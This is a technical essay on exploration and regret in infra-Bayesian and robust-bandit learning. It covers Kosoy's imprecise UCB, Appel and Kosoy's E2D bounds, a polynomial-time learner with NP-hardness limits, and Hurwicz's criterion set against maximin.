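Matolcsi considered adding laws that limit how bad everything else can be on average, so that good weather would no longer be a surprise. If the average is over a fixed number of rounds, an environment with longer and longer good and bad spells violates every such law. If it is over the agent's whole life, the law changes with the discount factor, and the class may stop being learnable. For example, an agent might have to spend half its life touching stoves to test a law under which stoves eventually turn things to gold.

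In a comment on Matolcsi's essay, Kosoy answered that an agent that touches the stove is exploring, which it must do to learn. A natural algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible law made that worthwhile. Matolcsi replied that this agent has already burned its hand many times, and that it is odd for the weather to remove the guarantee that it will stop. Kosoy then looked for a stronger requirement to rule out the behaviour, but the first candidates had problems. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, because it always remains possible that touching it helps in some way. That may be right about exploration, but the low-regret policy in the example doesn't touch the stove to learn anything. Choosing the policy with the highest prior-weighted value would narrow the options, but Matolcsi notes that such policies are usually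 too hard to compute.

### Why put probabilities on laws?

Infra-Bayesian agents use credal sets because they cannot put sensible probabilities on everything, so giving each law a precise prior weight may seem inconsistent. The weights matter because exploration in the two-armed example depends on them.

One of Kosoy's several answers to this challenge is that although the agent's hypotheses don't include the full truth, they probably include a *coarsening* of it, which is a law that describes it correctly but in less detail. A designer could start from an ideal prior that favours simple hypotheses but can't be computed, and replace each hypothesis with a law that the agent can handle. For example, a detailed simulation of the weather could become a law under which the chance of rain on an April day is between 20% and 50%. The law would have the same prior weight as the simulation. *Fundamentals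 of Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) describes a similar step for Markov decision processes, in which the agent merges states and uses credal sets for the transitions between them. The agent ignores the details of the original process but keeps a guarantee about its performance there.

Kosoy also reads the weights as a way to demand low regret under nearly all laws while demanding less under complex ones, rather than as degrees of belief. Complex laws take longer to learn, so no agent can have uniformly low regret under laws of unlimited complexity. This reading also fits the fact that several laws can be true at once. If the unknown arm's success probability always stays between 0.7 and 0.9, both the high law and the wide law are correct, so their weights cannot be the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities.

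The agent could use a credal set of priors over laws instead of a precise prior, or designers could look for policies with low regret under every law in a class, as Kosoy's papers do. But a credal set of priors can bring back the original problem. If the high law's weight may be anything from 0 to 1/2, the worst case for any trial is a weight of 0, so the agent never tries the unknown arm. Minimising the largest regret over the two laws avoids this, because never trying the arm has a regret of 20 under the high law, while the trial with checking has a regret of at most 4 under either law.

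### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles small problems whose state doesn't change. Its designers can combine hypotheses in a *classical mixture*, where each hypothesis has a weight and the agent averages over them, or in a *Knightian mixture*, where there are no weights and the agent takes the worst case.

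In one experiment, an infra-Bayesian agent chooses between two arms whose success probabilities may change every round. The first arm's probability can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and the second's anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average success rate of at least 0.4, and it would not switch even if the first arm repeatedly did better. Aryal and colleagues call this correct, because an adversary may be setting the probabilities. Compared with always pulling the better arm, the agent can lose at most 0.3 per round, while a Bayesian agent that is certain the first arm is better can lose 0.5. But the Bayesian agents tested were each certain of one extreme case, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

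The infra-Bayesian agent does learn in another experiment, the *trap bandit*. One arm succeeds with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, that is all there is to know. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000 on each pull. The agent uses a classical mixture for which arm is better and a Knightian mixture for whether the world is safe or risky. The table shows regret compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true world:

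| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, correct prior | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, correct prior | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

These figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. Under those assumptions, each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to the regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulls it once in a risky world. The Bayesian with the wrong prior typically pulls it more than 60 times. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4, so a regret of 39.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds.

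In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent outperforms a Bayesian whose prior is badly wrong but only matches one with the correct prior. The agents also don't plan their experiments. The infra-Bayesian agent picks whichever arm currently has the higher worst-case value, so the trap bandit doesn't test whether an agent that compares whole policies would explore more.

Both the success and the failure come from where the designers placed the ambiguity. The agent averages over which arm is better, so it quickly learns which one is. It takes the worst case over whether the world is safe, so it values the better arm as if the world were risky, at 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, and uses what it has learned to avoid that arm. The worse arm gives the same rewards in safe and risky worlds, so pulling it never reveals which kind of world the agent is in. An agent that also averaged over whether the world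 is safe, and already knew which arm was better, would avoid that arm only if it gave risky worlds a probability above 4%. If the designers had given safe worlds a weight of 99% and risky worlds 1%, the infra-Bayesian agent would have behaved exactly like the greedy Bayesian with that prior. Its median regret would have been 0.4 in the mostly safe setting and 609.6 in the mostly risky one.

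## Algorithms that are optimistic between hypotheses and pessimistic within them

An infra-Bayesian agent that averages over laws explores only if its prior gives enough weight to laws under which exploring increases its reward. Another family of algorithms uses no prior. The agent keeps every hypothesis that fits its data, calculates the reward it could guarantee if each one were true, and acts on the hypothesis with the highest guarantee. It chooses among hypotheses much as UCB chooses among arms, but it expects the worst that the chosen hypothesis allows.

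### The best guarantee as a benchmark

These algorithms are for robust bandits, in which an adversary picks each outcome's distribution from the credal set of the arm pulled. The agent knows a class of hypotheses, one of which is true throughout. Each hypothesis gives a credal set for every arm. The outcome can include information besides the reward. The benchmark for regret is V*, the highest worst-case expected reward per round under the true hypothesis.

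Kosoy illustrates this with the traffic lights of a small city. Residents of one neighbourhood drive to the beach or the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes at traffic lights. An arm is a choice of how long each light stays red and green. The outcome is the number of trips on each road, and the reward is minus the total time that drivers wait at red lights. The expected traffic on the third road and the expected total of beach and cinema trips are unknown but fixed. The split between beach and cinema can change every day, because of the weather, the films or the lights themselves. A hypothesis therefore gives a value to each of the two fixed numbers and leaves the split to the adversary.

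Suppose each cycle of lights lasts two minutes and the expected traffic, on Kosoy's scale from 0 to 1, is 0.4 on the third road and 0.8 for beach and cinema together. A driver whose light is red for a fraction u of the cycle waits u² minutes on average. If every light is red half the time, the total wait is 0.4 however the residents split. No other setting guarantees a lower total, so V* is −0.4.

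Now suppose that all the residents go to the beach every day. A planner who knew this could keep the light on the cinema road red almost permanently, make the light on the beach road red for a third of the cycle, and reduce the total daily wait to about 0.27. An agent that keeps all the lights even makes the wait 0.13 longer than the planner would, but it has no regret because the benchmark doesn't count this kind of missed improvement.

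Kosoy points out that the best arm in hindsight isn't well defined here, because the adversary responds only to the arm the agent actually pulls. There is no fact about what the other arms would have earned. For example, if an agent controlling the traffic lights had turned the light on the cinema road green, some residents might have gone to the cinema.

In the standard *adversarial bandit*, by contrast, the adversary fixes a reward for every arm before each pull. Algorithms such as Exp3 keep the regret against the best arm in hindsight to about √(KT) for K arms and T pulls, apart from a logarithmic factor. Kosoy and Pathak note that these algorithms also solve robust bandits when there are only a few arms. But ten possible durations for each of the four light phases make 10,000 arms, and after 10,000 days √(KT) is also 10,000, the most an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 could lose in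 that time. Other algorithms avoid this problem by assuming that the reward varies smoothly or linearly from arm to arm, but drivers may change their habits abruptly when a light gets slightly longer. Kosoy's assumption is weaker, because it requires only the adversary's set of options to vary regularly.

The choice of benchmark matters even more when each episode has several steps. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a 2021 result by Tian and colleagues that, in some robust Markov decision processes, regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length, whatever the algorithm. Regret against the best worst-case value need not grow exponentially.

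### Imprecise UCB step by step

Kosoy's algorithm, imprecise UCB (IUCB), works in cycles:

1. The agent starts with a confidence set that contains every hypothesis.
2. It finds the highest worst-case expected reward that any arm has under each hypothesis, and selects the hypothesis for which this is greatest.
3. It pulls the best arm for that hypothesis again and again, until the average outcome is further from what the hypothesis allows than chance can explain.
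4. It removes every hypothesis that this average contradicts and goes back to step 2.

The agent stays with one arm during a cycle because it learns little from a single outcome when the adversary can change the distribution every round. But credal sets are convex, so an average of permitted distributions is also permitted. The average outcome over n pulls of one arm should therefore be within about η/√n of what the true hypothesis allows, where the constant η sets how much random deviation the agent tolerates.

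The two laws from the infra-Bayesian version of the two-armed problem illustrate the rule, although Kosoy's regret bound does not cover laws of this kind. The high law (a success probability of 0.7 to 0.9 for the unknown arm) guarantees 0.7. The low law (0.1 to 0.3) guarantees only the known arm's 0.5, so the agent selects the high law and pulls the unknown arm. With η = 2, it keeps pulling that arm as long as the observed success rate is at least 0.7 − 2/√n.

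If the high law is true, the chance of falling below this line is at most about 1 in 3,000 at any given check. If the low law is true and the adversary sets the probability to 0.3, each pull adds 0.2 to the regret, and the agent typically rejects the high law after about 25 pulls, for a total regret of 5. If the adversary sets the probability to 0.1, each pull adds more regret, but the agent needs only about 12 pulls, so the total is again about 5. In both cases, the agent then returns to the known arm for good.

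The "right or informative" argument applies here too. As long as the true hypothesis is still in the set, the selected hypothesis guarantees at least V*. While the average outcome stays close to what the selected hypothesis allows, the agent gets nearly the guaranteed amount, so its regret over a cycle of n rounds is at most about η√n. If there are M cycles in T rounds, the total regret is at most about η√(MT).

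The example also shows that an agent can give up reward without incurring regret against a worst-case benchmark. Suppose the agent also considers the wide law, with a range from 0.1 to 0.9, and the adversary always uses 0.6. After about 400 pulls, the agent has rejected both narrower laws. The wide law guarantees only 0.1 from the unknown arm, so the agent switches to the known arm and earns 0.5 per round from then on, instead of the 0.6 it was earning. Its regret is still zero or less, because V* under the wide law is 0.5.

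### What the regret bound depends on

Kosoy proves a bound for hypotheses that state linear equations about the expected outcome, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips average 0.8". If Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses and W the number of equations, IUCB's regret against V* is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

Z² × (1/s + 1) × R × √(WT).

The first bound does not depend on the number of arms, so there can be infinitely many. If the best arm's guarantee exceeds those of its competitors by a fixed gap, a second bound grows only with the logarithm of T.

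The constants s and R have no equivalent in the classical theory of linear bandits, as Kosoy explains in *linear infra bayesian bandits*, an online post about this work. R is a generalised condition number, which reflects how strongly the equations can magnify errors, and s is a generalised sine, which measures the angle at which the equations cut through the edge of the space of outcomes.

To see why the angle matters, suppose the possible outcomes fill a disc of radius 1 and a hypothesis confines the expected outcome to a straight line across it. If the line passes 0.99 from the centre, the adversary can choose any point on it within 0.14 of the middle of the segment inside the disc. If the line passes 1 from the centre, it touches the disc at a single point and the adversary has no choice. An error of 0.01 in the line's position can therefore change the worst-case reward by 0.14. If the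 line passes near the centre, the same error barely changes how far the adversary can move.

According to Kosoy, both constants behave well when hypotheses concern conditional probabilities. One example in the published version is a doctor who adjusts a patient's medication every month. The doctor has a model of how the dose affects one symptom, and of how likely another symptom is given the rest. Nobody can predict the remaining symptom, so the hypotheses leave it unspecified.

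### Why a minimum reward is hard to learn from

A hypothesis could also be an inequality, for example that an arm's expected reward is at least 0.7. Kosoy remarks that simple problems of this kind often have poor regret bounds. This is because an adversary can hide a good arm by giving the other arms higher rewards than it has to.

Suppose each arm is a point in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and θ is an unknown direction. Let θ·x be how far arm x extends in that direction, which is at most 1. If the expected reward of every arm x equals θ·x, the agent can find θ by trying d different directions often enough to average out the noise. Now suppose the hypotheses require only that the expected reward be at least θ·x. The adversary can then give a reward of exactly 1/2 for every arm x with θ·x below 1/2. All these arms look the same, and pulling one shows only that its θ·x is at most 1/2.

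The agent has to keep guessing until it finds an arm with a minimum above 1/2. About 1 in 100 directions meets this condition in 20 dimensions, but only about 1 in 20 million does in 100 dimensions. Until the agent finds one, it loses 1/2 per round compared with the best arm, which guarantees 1.

Equations make this kind of hiding harder. In the traffic example, the adversary can move trips from the beach to the cinema, but it can't change their expected sum, so the average outcome always reveals the total. Inequalities also aren't a problem when there are only two arms, because the agent has nowhere to search.

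### Weighing regret against information

IUCB always pulls the best arm for some hypothesis, so it can fail to pull an arm that is worth pulling only for information. Appel and Kosoy instead weigh regret against information directly. They build on the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 to measure how hard it is to learn to act well in a given class of models.

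In each round, the agent has a forecast of the outcome of every action, and it considers plans that choose an action at random with certain probabilities. Under any plan, some models would produce outcomes so similar to the forecast that the agent could hardly tell them apart. The coefficient is

the smallest, over all plans, of the largest regret per round under any model that the plan can hardly distinguish from the forecast.

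A model counts as hard to distinguish if its squared Hellinger distance from the forecast, averaged over the plan's actions, is at most ε². (The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.) A plan can be good even if it looks bad under some model, provided that following it would soon reveal the difference between that model and the forecast.

In the two-armed problem with p fixed, let the models be p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, let the forecast be 0.1, and let ε² = 0.01. The squared distance between the two models is 0.4 on the unknown arm and 0 on the known arm. A plan that never pulls the unknown arm can't distinguish the models, so it could have a regret of 0.4 per round. If the plan pulls the unknown arm slightly more than once in 40 rounds, the average squared distance exceeds 0.01 and p = 0.9 is ruled out. Under the remaining model, p = 0.1,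 these pulls add about 0.01 regret per round. The coefficient is therefore about 0.01, and the best plan includes a small, regular amount of exploration.

Appel and Kosoy change the definition in three ways to allow credal sets:

- The distance becomes asymmetric. A model is at distance 0 from the forecast if its credal set contains the forecast. A forecast of 0.8 is therefore at distance 0 from the high law and also from the wide law, because either could have produced the same data.
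- Regret becomes the model's best worst-case value minus the reward that the forecast predicts for the plan. Using the model's own worst case would charge the plan for bad outcomes that the adversary may not choose.
- The cut-off at ε² becomes gradual. A model with twice the permitted squared distance still counts, but with half the weight. With the sharp cut-off, Appel and Kosoy could not prove any guarantee for models further away.

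Their algorithm, Estimations to Decisions (E2D), obtains a forecast each round, acts on the plan that minimises this revised coefficient, and drops models whose total distance from past forecasts has exceeded a budget β. With ε = √(β/T), its regret against V* is at most

2T × coefficient + total overestimate of reward + 2Tδ,

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For a finite class of models, the budget is ln(2 × number of models / δ). With δ = 0.01, that is about 12 for a thousand models and 19 for a million, so a much larger class adds little to the cost of estimation.

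### The pessimistic bettor

The middle term in this bound is new. Accurate forecasts can be much too high when the models are credal sets, which can't happen with ordinary models. Appel and Kosoy give the example of an arm that, according to a true model, returns at least 0.7 on average. The environment returns 0.8, and the agent keeps forecasting 0.9. Its forecasts fit the model perfectly, because 0.9 is at least 0.7, but the agent receives less than it forecast every round and may keep pulling the arm because it expects 0.9.

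They solve this with an estimator that works like a prediction market. Each model has a bettor, who gains wealth whenever the model is true and the forecast lies outside the model's credal set. In every round, the estimator sets the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome. If the forecasts kept contradicting a true model, its bettor would eventually have more wealth than the total, which is impossible. So the forecasts must come to agree with every true model.

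A *pessimistic bettor* has no model and always bets that the reward will be lower than the forecast. After each round, the estimator multiplies this bettor's wealth by

1 + c × (forecast reward − actual reward),

where c is about 0.008 for a horizon of 10,000 rounds. The pessimistic bettor starts with about half the total wealth. Forecasts of 0.9 for an arm that returns 0.8 would typically double this wealth in about 840 rounds, leaving nothing for the other bettors. The estimator therefore has to lower its forecasts well before then. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total overestimate is at most

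√T × (1.67 + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

For 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, this is about 470, or 0.047 per round.

The pessimistic bettor only corrects forecasts for actions that the agent takes, so it does not make the agent cautious about untried arms. The agent's willingness to explore comes from the coefficient, which still compares every plan with the best that any plausible model would guarantee.

For an infinite class, the estimator uses a finite grid of models and enlarges each credal set to include everything close to it. This ensures that at least one enlarged model is true, even if none of the original models was.

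### Taking advantage of a friendly environment

Appel and Kosoy argue that an agent that compares itself with worst cases must still exploit an environment that is not hostile if it has low regret on every hypothesis in the class. Several hypotheses can be true at once, so the agent's average reward must come close to, or exceed, the highest reward that any true hypothesis guarantees.

This changes the case where the adversary always used 0.6. The agent settled for the known arm's 0.5 because the wide law was the only true one in its class. If the class also contains a law with a range from 0.55 to 0.65, that law is also true and guarantees 0.55. Going back to the known arm would then give the agent a regret of 0.05 per round under that law, so an algorithm with low regret has to stay with the unknown arm.

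The agent benefits from such regularities only if some hypothesis describes them. Even then, it may waste a windfall, as in Matolcsi's example of the hot stove.

### Bounds for bandits and for reinforcement learning

For Kosoy's linear problems, the new method reduces a factor of Z² in the bound to Z. If the hypotheses form a ten-dimensional space, the new bound is about ten times lower.

Appel and Kosoy also apply it to robust Markov decision processes in which the agent doesn't know the sets of possible transitions. They treat an entire policy as one action and an entire episode as one outcome. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, the regret against the best worst-case value is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

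H × √(S³AT).

The earlier bound, by Tian and colleagues, was of order H² × (SAT²)^(1/3). Appel and Kosoy add the assumption that the environment has some permitted way of keeping the expected reward for the rest of an episode at or below 1, which accounts for one factor of H in the difference between the bounds. Without that factor, and ignoring constants, the new bound becomes lower than the earlier one after S⁷A episodes, or about 560,000 for six states and two actions.

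The proof replaces each hypothesis with a simpler one that specifies a single action in each state and a lower bound on the sum of that action's immediate reward and a value for the next state. If the original hypothesis is true, so is its replacement, and low regret under the replacement implies low regret under the original. The replacements are inequalities, which can make learning very slow when there are many arms, but here the regret grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions.

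The theory does not determine the best possible regret as closely as its classical counterpart. The table compares the upper and lower bounds for three rates at which the coefficient might shrink as ε goes to zero, leaving out the cost of estimation:

| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | does not apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
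| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

At a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000 and T^(1/2) is 1,000, so the gap in the second row is large. The bounds still determine when an algorithm can keep regret below T^p for some p < 1. E2D can do this if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the forecasts are good enough, but no algorithm can if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε.

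Appel and Kosoy ignore how much computation the agent needs, so their results don't make it practical. They leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T in robust Markov decision processes.

### A learner that runs in polynomial time

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case. The arms fill one ball and the outcomes another, each with any number of dimensions. The reward is linear, and the true hypothesis consists of linear equations that connect the arm to the expected outcome. The equations must also cut through the ball of outcomes at more than a minimum angle.

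The agent maintains an ellipsoidal estimate of what the adversary can do. This estimate starts almost empty and grows, whereas IUCB starts with every hypothesis and rules some out. In the simpler of two versions, the agent pulls one arm throughout each block of n rounds. If the estimate allows no outcome for some arm, the agent pulls that arm. Otherwise, it pulls the arm with the highest worst-case reward over the outcomes in the estimate. This is optimistic because the estimate includes only what the data require, so the adversary may be able to produce lower rewards than the estimate allows.

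At the end of the block, the agent checks whether the average outcome lies inside the estimate. If so, the agent got nearly the reward it expected, and the block cost about √n at most. If not, the agent enlarges the estimate. Such a block may cost as much as n, but each enlargement increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so there are only about ln n of them. The total is about

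n ln n + T/√n,

which is of order T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, if the agent chooses n = T^(2/3).

The better version lets the agent end a block early. It considers every possible outcome but adds a penalty to the reward of those far outside the estimate:

score of an arm = lowest value, over all outcomes, of (reward + λ × squared distance from the estimate's centre, measured on the scale of the ellipsoid).

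The agent pulls the arm with the highest score. It ends the block as soon as the squared distance of the average outcome, multiplied by the number of pulls, reaches 1, so a larger distance ends the block after fewer pulls. With λ = √T, the regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on this rate, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. Kosoy and Pathak report that the AI model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from their notes on the slower algorithm.

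Choosing an arm is the difficult computation, because the agent must maximise a score that is itself a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite the minimum as a maximum, which leaves a single quadratic problem. This problem has six constraints in any number of dimensions, and a 2016 algorithm by Daniel Bienstock solves problems of this kind in polynomial time to any desired accuracy.

### Small changes that make the problem intractable

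Kosoy and Pathak show that this special case is close to the limit of what an efficient algorithm can do. Each of the following changes makes the problem NP-hard, so an efficient learner would also provide efficient randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think impossible:

- The outcomes form a *simplex* instead of a ball. A simplex is the natural shape when the outcome is one item from a finite list, because the expected outcome is then a list of probabilities.
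- The arms form a shape with flat faces, such as a cube. A cube in n dimensions has only 2n faces but 2ⁿ corners, and the best arm may be at any of them.
- The coefficients of the outcome in the equations depend on the arm.

In all three cases, finding the best arm is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. An efficient learner would make it easy, because that person could simulate the adversary, run the learner until its average regret was small, and take the arm the learner pulled in a randomly chosen round.

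Achieving low regret can also be computationally hard when the best arm for each hypothesis is easy to find. In another example, each arm is a group of k people, and each hypothesis specifies one group as the best arm, so planning is trivial once the agent knows the hypothesis. The adversary shows the agent the same map of who knows whom in every round, and the reward is the share of pairs in the chosen group who know each other. Any group whose members all know each other could be the one that the true hypothesis specifies. To get low regret, the agent has to find such a group by itself, which is an NP-hard problem.

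These results concern the hardest problems in each class, so particular cases may still be easy. But the efficient algorithm covers neither of Kosoy's examples. In the medical example, the doctor sees one of eight combinations of symptoms, so the space of outcomes is a simplex. In the traffic example, the waiting times are not linear in the durations of the lights.

### When training never shows the feared transitions

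Most research on learning in robust Markov decision processes studies a different problem. As Appel and Kosoy describe it, the agent trains in an ordinary environment with fixed transition probabilities, usually a simulator. The goal is a policy that does well after training, when an adversary may choose the worst environment within a certain distance of the training environment.

This can make learning impossible, however well the agent explores. Suppose a robot trains in a simulated warehouse where the floor is always dry, but in the real warehouse it may step onto a wet patch in up to 10% of episodes. On the patch, one of two actions earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, and the robot has seen nothing that would show which is which. If it picks one at random, it loses up to 0.05 per episode on average compared with the best robust policy. Neither more dry episodes nor optimism would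 reduce this loss, because the robot cannot reach the wet patch in training.

Robust bandits avoid this problem because the agent learns in the same environment that determines its reward. If the adversary never uses a certain response, the agent loses nothing by not knowing about it. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm relies on this, since it may never learn the full set of outcomes that the adversary could choose. A robot that learned in the real warehouse would find out what to do on a wet floor the first few times it stepped on one.

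Appel and Kosoy mention one earlier line of work on robust Markov decision processes with this feature, by Lim, Xu and Mannor (2013). In that setting, each state–action pair either has one fixed distribution or lets an adversary choose one from a set the agent already knows. The agent only has to learn which pairs are adversarial. Appel and Kosoy's setting is much more general because the agent must also learn the sets, but they have no efficient algorithm for it.

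## Replacing the worst-case rule with a mixture of worst and best case

Infra-Bayesian agents and the algorithms for robust bandits both assume that whatever a hypothesis leaves unspecified will turn out as badly as possible. An obvious way to soften this assumption is to give the best case some weight too.

### Hurwicz's criterion

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed such a rule in 1951, for decisions where the evidence is too thin to support probabilities. The agent picks a number t between 0 and 1 and values each option at

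t × worst case + (1 − t) × best case.

The rule is maximin when t = 1 and maximax when t = 0. Hurwicz first applied it to payoffs. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) describes an extension to partly known probabilities, which Hurwicz also suggested. The worst and best cases are then the lowest and highest expected reward over a credal set.

In the two-armed problem, a single pull of the unknown arm is worth 0.1t + 0.9(1 − t) = 0.9 − 0.8t, where t is the weight on the worst case. The agent prefers it to the known arm's 0.5 when t is below 0.5. With equal weights, the agent compares the midpoint of the unknown arm's range with 0.5. Minimax regret without randomisation leads to the same comparison, and *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (2021) finds a similar match in treatment choice. With more options, the criteria can favour different choices. *Decision-Making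 with Belief Functions* (2018) gives an example with four acts in which maximin, maximax, minimax regret and Hurwicz's criterion with equal weights each rank a different act first.

The main argument for the criterion is that when an agent has no idea how likely any state is, it can reasonably care only about the best and worst payoffs. The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a simplified version. It assumes that the agent shouldn't care which state brings which payoff, or whether two states are counted as one when each option pays the same in both. Suppose one option pays 10, 0 and 0 in three states, and another pays 0, 10 and 10. Each pays the same in the last two states, so the agent can merge them. The first option then pays 10 and 0, and the second pays 0 and 10. These are the same payoffs in a different order, so the agent must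 be indifferent. An option that pays 0, 5 and 10 lies between these two, so it must be equally good.

This result doesn't determine how to combine the two payoffs. *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 2011; first printed in 1972) gives a later version of the result. The mathematician John Milnor found axioms that lead to the weighted average itself.

The conclusion is also a reason to doubt the axioms. Payoffs of 0, 2 and 10 count as no worse than payoffs of 0, 8 and 10, although the second option is never worse and sometimes better. To avoid this, *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* weights every payoff according to its rank, from worst to best.

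This fault matters for exploration. In the million-round version of the two-armed problem, requiring 500 successes in 1,000 trial pulls instead of 600 greatly reduces the largest regret. But the two trials do as well as each other at p = 0.1, and also at p = 0.9, so Hurwicz's criterion cannot choose between them for any value of t.

### Would it make an infra-Bayesian agent less pessimistic?

The criterion does make the agent explore. The table shows how it values three policies over 100 rounds when p is fixed somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9:

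| Policy | t = 1 (maximin) | t = 0.75 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.25 | t = 0 (maximax) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull the known arm | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always pull the unknown arm | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Trial rule (ten pulls, keep after six successes) | 46.0 | 57.0 | 68.0 | 79.0 | 89.9 |

With t = 0.75, the agent would refuse a single pull of the unknown arm, which is worth only 0.3, but it prefers the trial to never trying. It has this preference for any t below about 0.91. Over a million rounds, a trial of 1,000 pulls is worthwhile for any t below about 0.999. For these policies, the agent makes the same choices as a Bayesian who assigns probability t to p = 0.1 and 1 − t to p = 0.9.

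An infra-Bayesian agent with only the wide law, under which the success probability may change every round, would explore too. The trial with continued checking is worth 46 in the worst case and about 90 in the best, so it again beats the known arm when t is below about 0.91. This requires the agent to keep to its plan. If it reconsiders each pull from scratch with t = 0.25, it values the next pull of the unknown arm at 0.7 after any number of failures, because the wide law always allows a success probability of 0.9. It then never leaves that arm, even if the arm succeeds only 10% of the time.

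The right value of t also varies from problem to problem. In the trap bandit, Aryal and colleagues applied plain maximin to whether the world was safe or risky, so their agent valued the better arm at −9.3 per pull. With Hurwicz's criterion the value would be 0.7 − 10t, which exceeds the worse arm's 0.3 only if t is below 0.04. An agent with t = 0.5 would therefore be as cautious as before. An agent with t = 0.03 that knew which arm was better would start with it even if 99% of worlds were risky. In this calculation t acts as the probability that the world is risky, which the designers had declined to give.

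Giving weight to the best case also breaks the "Nirvana trick", which infra-Bayesian theorists use to model predictors. In Newcomb's problem, an opaque box contains a million dollars only if a reliable predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box and leave a second one containing a thousand dollars. The trick allows both predictions but assigns infinite reward to any history in which the prediction is wrong. The worst case then always involves a correct prediction, so a maximin agent takes only the opaque box. The trick fails under Hurwicz's criterion with t below 1, because the best case is a wrong prediction, which makes every policy infinitely valuable. Laws avoid the problem if they specify directly what the predictor does under each policy.

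### Reducing the mixture to maximin

In an online forum, Kosoy argued that infra-Bayesian agents don't need a new rule, because maximin with a different credal set already makes the choices that Hurwicz's criterion recommends. The construction has four steps:

1. Find the option with the highest Hurwicz value.
2. Find the distribution in the credal set that gives this option its highest expected reward.
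3. Mix every distribution in the set with that favourable one, giving weight t to the original and 1 − t to the favourable one.
4. Apply ordinary maximin to the new set.

In the two-armed problem with a single pull and t = 0.25, the unknown arm has the higher Hurwicz value, 0.7, and the distribution most favourable to it is p = 0.9. Mixing in that distribution with weight 0.75 raises the lowest success probability from 0.1 to 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.7 and leaves the highest at 0.9. Maximin on this narrower range picks the unknown arm, because its worst case of 0.7 is better than the known arm's 0.5.

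In the new set, an option's worst case is t times its old worst case plus 1 − t times its expected reward under the favourable distribution. That expected reward cannot exceed the option's own best case, so no option's new worst case exceeds its Hurwicz value. The two are equal for the option found in the first step, which has the highest Hurwicz value, so maximin selects it.

Maximin may not recommend every option that Hurwicz's criterion allows. For example, when t = 0.5, the two arms tie under Hurwicz's criterion. If the first step selects the known arm, every p is equally favourable to that arm, so the agent might mix in p = 0.1. The new range is then 0.1 to 0.5, and maximin recommends only the known arm.

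The construction also works for whole policies. With t = 0.9 and 100 rounds, the new set contains every prior over p that assigns p = 0.9 a probability of at least 10%. The trial rule's worst-case expected total over this set is 50.4, so it beats the known arm under maximin.

However, the new set depends on what the agent wants as well as what it knows. Suppose the agent were rewarded for the unknown arm's failures instead of its successes. The favourable distribution would then be p = 0.1 and, with t = 0.25, the new range would be 0.1 to 0.3. The same ignorance about the arm therefore gives one agent the high law's range and the other the low law's range. The reduction also saves no work, because its first step is to solve the original problem.

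### When the reduction is cheap

Kosoy also claims that the change of credal set often makes little difference to an agent with a *simplicity prior*, which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. In a typical version, each extra bit of description halves the weight.

If the whole prior over laws is treated as one large credal set, the reduction multiplies the weight of every law by t and gives the remaining 1 − t to the favourable distribution. Setting t to 1/2 is like adding one bit to every law's description, and setting it to 1/1,000 is like adding about ten bits, so the laws keep much of their influence unless t is very small. At t = 0 the laws have no weight, and the agent is an ordinary Bayesian with a single distribution.

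The favourable distribution depends on the agent's utility function (here, its reward). If that function is simple, the distribution may need only a slightly longer description than the original prior, so a simplicity prior would already give it a reasonable weight. If the function takes 1,000 bits to describe, a simplicity prior might give the distribution a weight of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, whereas the reduction gives it 1 − t. Kosoy accepts that the resulting prior is then rather biased. Kosoy regards the two rules as essentially equivalent when the utility function is simple and t is moderate, but the forum post only sketches this part of the argument.

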